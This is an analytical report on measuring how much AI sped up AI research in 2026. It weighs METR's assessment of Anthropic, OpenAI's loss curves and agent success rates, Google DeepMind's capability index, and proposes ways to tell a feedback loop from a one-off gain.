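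Kwa would have liked to test the model on the years before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible. The model is about how automation affects research, and there was hardly any automation before 2025.

Run backwards to January 2025, the shortcut implies that AI could do 10% of research tasks if 1/v is 1.5 and 25% if it is 4.2. With α at 0.21, AI would have sped up research by 2% in the first case and 6% in the second. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to reveal a difference of four percentage points. Even a perfect fit to the years before 2025 would therefore have confirmed only the familiar part of the equation, in which people and compute produce better algorithms.

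Measuring automation directly is more promising. Kwa suggests estimating today's f from randomised trials, surveys of lab employees, or transcripts of real work, with one AI judging whether another succeeded and how hard the task was. Repeating these studies over time would give v, and so would testing older models on the jobs people now give to newer ones. Self-reports can be wrong, however. In an early-2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

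In July, Kwa (2026) tried a different source, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91. The implied speed-up in coding itself varies much more. It is at least 23-fold if code replaces other work poorly, because researchers will have moved time away from coding, but only about fivefold if code replaces it well, because they will have moved time towards coding.

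The weaker point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as before. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, and helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to around 2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

Converting the July figure of 2.5x into f takes another assumption. In the February model, 1 / (1 − f) is the factor by which AI multiplies the size of the research workforce, whereas the July figure is the factor by which AI multiplies each researcher's output. The AI Futures Model assumes that 100 times as many coders are worth a tenfold speed-up. By that rule, 2.5x per researcher is equivalent to a workforce 6.25 times as large, or 84% automation. Treating the two measures as interchangeable would give 60%.

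The midpoint run doesn't reach 60% until early 2027 or 84% until mid-2028. Restarting the shortcut from the second quarter of 2026, with 1/v still at 2.85, gives 99% automation around the start of 2031 if automation starts at 60%, and in the second half of 2029 if it starts at 84%. For 84% to be right, automation would also have to have risen from at most 50% in January to 84% a few months later, which is faster than any value of v in Kwa's range allows. In that case, either AI was already doing more of the research in January than Kwa guessed, or the automation curve is steeper than the model assumes.

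## Checking the curves against measured progress in 2026

Every forecast with an acceleration term needs an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and for most of 2026 the only estimates came from surveys and small trials. The best evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November and draws on the company's internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason.

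### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and data on how much its employees spent on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

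The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has been around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

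METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9x. Suppose the AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that compute was growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. Together they were adding 1.08 OOMs a year, and growth 1.9 times as fast would add 2.05. Compute still supplies 0.60 of that, so algorithms must supply the other 1.45, which is 28x a year, or three times their old rate. With Epoch AI's estimate of 6x a year for algorithms as the starting point, the same calculation gives 2.6 times the old rate.

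Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He adds that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had the full evidence, were unsure how to fit it together.

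### How the 1.9x changes with the analysis

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x.

The 1.4x figure matters because Anthropic may have been catching up. METR lists an unusually slow start, between 2023 and 2025, among the reasons its estimate could be too high. A company that starts behind its rivals can copy what they have shown to work, so its curve can steepen while the frontier advances at the same speed. But if Anthropic uses AI in research more effectively than other companies do, averaging them together would hide a real effect.

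Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR later got 1.9x by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the results from released models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on three models that nobody outside the company can test.

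The choice of date for the break can also create or remove an acceleration. Epoch AI's table of record scores on its public index runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6 points in March 2025, to GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6 in March 2026. Drawing one straight line up to a chosen model and another line after it gives:

| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
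| GPT-5 (7 August 2025, 150.0) | 15.2 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025, 150.3) | 10.9 | 20.2 | 1.9 |

The two breaks are two months and 0.3 points apart, and Epoch's interval for GPT-5 Pro alone is 3.6 points wide. METR had a longer baseline and more models, so its estimate is more reliable than either row, but it uses only one year of data after the break.

METR also gives reasons why 1.9x might be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, which an average over the year would understate, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than AI's effects in the world. But the index is weighted towards tasks that a computer or another model can grade. If AI research has sped up mainly on such tasks, progress on open-ended work could be slower than the index suggests.

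### The 80% attributed to AI

METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It reached this figure partly by elimination, since training compute had not grown any faster. It also judged the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Interviewees described AI mostly as an assistant and said its fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR expects those contributions to grow soon.

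The 80% is a judgement, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers it very uncertain. Elimination is weak evidence here because any cause METR missed could be counted in AI's share. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out more experiments, more staff or a better training method that people invented. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would speed up if companies put more compute into experiments, even with no help from AI.

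The timing raises another difficulty. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Suppose growth stayed at 1.9 times the old rate all year, so that the extra growth was always 0.9 times the old rate. If AI supplied half of that at first, other causes supplied 0.45. By October 2026, with AI supplying 80%, they supplied only 0.18. The other causes must then have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for example, a new training method gave a burst of easy gains that then ran out. Alternatively, total growth may still have been rising, as some of METR's evidence suggests, or AI's share may be lower than 80%.

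The 80% can be converted into uplift, the measure that the AI Futures Model uses. If progress is g times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, then without AI the pace would be g − s(g − 1), and

uplift = g / [g − s(g − 1)]

| Pace relative to the past | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |
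| 3x | 1.5x | 2.14x | 3x |

The middle cell matches the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used in November to filter their simulations. METR claims only that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration, which at a pace of 2x means an uplift of at least 1.33x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration at the 1.4x pace for all developers, uplift is 1.3x.

These figures measure overall progress. AI speeds up software research but not the growth of compute, so its effect on software alone is larger. Software progress is about 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, given the growth rates used earlier, a pace of 1.9x and a share of 80%. Aschenbrenner had forecast a speed-up of 1.5x to 2x for 2026–27. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

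Anthropic's own estimates were similar, but it published a weaker version of them. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR and Anthropic used much of the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

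### What staff report and what their choices imply

Employees give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

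Even if the 12x figure is accurate, it implies a much smaller effect on progress. In Kwa's February model, the speed of research scales with labour to the power of about 0.21, so a workforce 12 times as productive makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If staff exaggerate fourfold, the true gain is 3x and progress is 1.26 times as fast. Using the polls to confirm a particular speed-up in overall progress would therefore require knowing both the exaggeration and the exponent.

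Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers may well be exaggerated. In METR's 2025 trial, which randomly decided whether programmers could use AI on each task, they thought it had made them faster when it had made them slower. The paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, adds that economists and machine learning experts had also wrongly predicted time savings of 38% to 39%. METR (2026) reports that newer data suggest recent models do speed programmers up, but by then the group could no longer rely on trials of this design.

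Surveys also have problems. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing may have influenced the answers. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about 4x at Anthropic and about 2x in one of METR's own surveys, both with strong warnings about interpretation.

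In *Research acceleration*, published in November, OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

A simple model can turn those answers into an uplift. Suppose output is A × L^α × C^(1−α), where L is staff, C is compute and A is the boost from agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without them, then A × 0.6^α = 1. If the same holds with 70% of its compute, A × 0.7^(1−α) = 1. Both equations hold when α is about 0.41 and A is about 1.23, which means agents make research about 23% faster. This estimate still rests on opinions about a hypothetical swap, and a whole company might gain or lose more than a single team. It is much closer to the low end of METR's range than to the results of the Slack polls.

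OpenAI also measures how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Assume that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, as in METR's time-horizon method, and place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The horizons are then:

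| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The 50% horizon is still far below the benchmark's, but it doubles about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely moves, which helps explain why Naam, who looks at 80% success, finds real work falling ever further behind the forecasts. Three of the four values lie below the task groups used to calculate them, the 80% values by a long way, but these agree with the horizon of about 15 minutes that Naam reports.

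Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code to serve models. Research can't speed up much if people still have to do most of the steps that take the longest.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's records show a larger acceleration than Anthropic's, but on a different measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown, because each further doubling of effective compute reduces the loss by less as a model approaches the lowest possible loss.

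The factor of seven depends on a baseline period in which loss fell very little. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its main models were still near 0.90 at the end of 2025. That is a fall of about 0.03 a year, and seven times that is about 0.2 a year. Almost all of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a baseline starting at GPT-4 would put the ratio in the dozens. A baseline from GPT-3.5 to the much larger GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876 in early 2025, would put it at about four.

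The loss probably stayed flat largely because of the model sizes OpenAI chose. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could lower the loss by training a bigger model, but for most of those years it focused on reasoning and later stages of training. Returning to larger base models would make the loss fall quickly for a while, even without any feedback from AI.

The measurement may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for the switch. If the new tokens each contain more text, they are harder to predict, so a better model can show the same loss per token as an older one. That would make the early years look flatter than they were. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that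 this explains the acceleration, and a change of tokenizer in 2024 could not by itself have caused a fall in 2026.

OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of the acceleration to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki, its chief scientist, thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027. He is thinking of mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems soon after the loss reached about 0.76. Pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but Pachocki argues that pretraining researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

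In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

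A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for other gains becoming harder to find, or if that help grew after the October data ended. The earlier statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's is an executive's description.

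| Developer | Measure | Change in pace | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI | 1.9x since October 2025 | About 80% from AI, in METR's judgement |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | About 7x since early 2026 | Mostly research and compute, less from automation |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | No significant change by October 2026 | Compute and organisation, for the one model above trend |

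AI writes much of the code at all three companies, so heavy use of AI isn't enough to produce an acceleration that shows up in an index. If feedback explains Anthropic's curve, its models or the way its researchers use them must differ from Google DeepMind's.

### An earlier acceleration that AI did not cause

Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* analysis had found an earlier possible break in the spring of 2024, when the rate of capability growth nearly doubled. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration more broadly by fitting several curves to each of four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models.

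AI did little AI research in 2024, and it was speeding up research by only 2% to 6% at the start of 2025, according to the calculation in the section on Kwa's model. A near-doubling of measured progress can therefore come from one new way of training and using models, and a second near-doubling in late 2025 could have a similar cause. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the 1.9x is in addition to most of the earlier change.

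The two explanations are easy to confuse. On the older trends, effective compute grows by about 1.08 OOMs a year. If a company takes a year to fully exploit a new method worth one more OOM, growth nearly doubles for that year. Once every model uses the method, growth returns to the old rate from a higher level. Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern over several years, because a company can raise the share of training compute devoted to it from almost nothing to about half, but can't repeat the increase.

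Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, weighed signs of this kind in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He also looked at measures other than benchmarks. Revenue growth at the leading companies was speeding up, mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow after it had caught up with OpenAI. The price of renting compute might also have been rising, as we would expect if better algorithms made each chip more valuable faster than factories could add chips.

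### Scales, ceilings and curves

Unlike revenue and prices, a capability index has no natural unit. Epoch's method uses a scale on which an S-shaped curve links ability to benchmark scores, but another curve could rank every model in the same order with different gaps between them. If four models released a year apart score 10, 20, 30 and 50, progress appears to double in the last year. On a scale that stretches the lower part, the same models could score 10, 30, 50 and 70, which shows no acceleration. The rankings give no reason to prefer either scale. The 1.9x figure means more if the index also tracks an outside measure, such as effective compute or the length of tasks that AI can do.

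Time horizons do have a natural unit, but the test is now too easy to measure the latest models precisely. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The interval extends from below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours to 11 times that estimate. Anthropic's own tests of research ability had also begun to saturate by August, according to Benzinga (2026).

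With intervals this wide, an exponential curve and an S-shaped one can fit the same data. Let x be the horizon on an exponential that doubles every four months. An S-curve that starts out the same way but levels off at a ceiling K gives a horizon of x / (1 + x/K). Starting from 12 hours in February 2026:

| Date | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
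| February 2026 | 12 hours | 11.9 hours | 10.7 hours |
| February 2027 | 96 hours | 88 hours | 49 hours |
| February 2028 | 768 hours | 434 hours | 88 hours |

In February 2026 all three curves were well inside METR's interval. An interval that wide would still not separate them a year later, but by 2028 the highest is almost nine times the lowest. Data from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about its ceiling, so a good fit to either an S-curve or an exponential doesn't show whether growth will soon slow. Curves that bend upwards pose the same problem, and several of those that Epoch AI tested did about equally well.

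A forecaster can narrow the choice by explaining what would cause the bend. METR looked for such causes at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new algorithms would stop progress over the following 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### How forecasts have fared

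In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies were already at $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

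The second error looks larger than it is because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly near the top. A forecaster whose timing is wrong by several months can therefore miss by 50 points or more. The revenue forecast better shows how late people were.

Todd's results show that cautious forecasts did badly, but don't test the acceleration term. Someone who left out feedback and underestimated the growth of algorithmic efficiency would have made the same mistakes, as Cotra did in 2020. Company leaders may have done well because they knew about unreleased models and planned spending, rather than because they had a better theory of how AI improves itself.

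### Telling a feedback loop from a one-off gain

The simplest test is to keep measuring. If a new training method caused Anthropic's acceleration, growth in the AECI should fall back towards its old rate once the company has fully exploited the method. If AI gives a fixed boost, growth should stay near 1.9 times the old rate. If a feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress, growth should keep rising as the models improve. METR's interval for one year of data is 1.5x to 2.8x, so another year of similar quality could probably rule out a return to the old rate but might not distinguish a steady 1.9x from a rise to 2.5x. Researchers would also have to adjust for any change in compute growth.

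A feedback loop should also speed up the areas of research where AI helps most. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models, and a company could check whether it is progressing faster in the areas where its agents are better. A gain confined to one stage of training would instead point to a new method. Comparing companies would help if they published their indices, compute and use of AI in the same form. If Google DeepMind's index began to bend as its agents needed less steering, without a jump in compute, that would be stronger evidence of feedback than Anthropic's curve alone.

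A company could separate the causes by randomly assigning teams either its newest internal model or one from six months earlier, then comparing how much each team reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. This would measure uplift from results instead of opinions. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether uplift rises with capability, and how fast.

The speed of that rise determines whether the loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the requirement at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index. At 20 points a year, the faster of the rates calculated from Epoch's table, the index gains ten points in six months, and research would have to become about four times as productive in that time. An AI company whose uplift went from 1.7x to 2x in six months would be speeding up, but far too slowly to meet that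 requirement.
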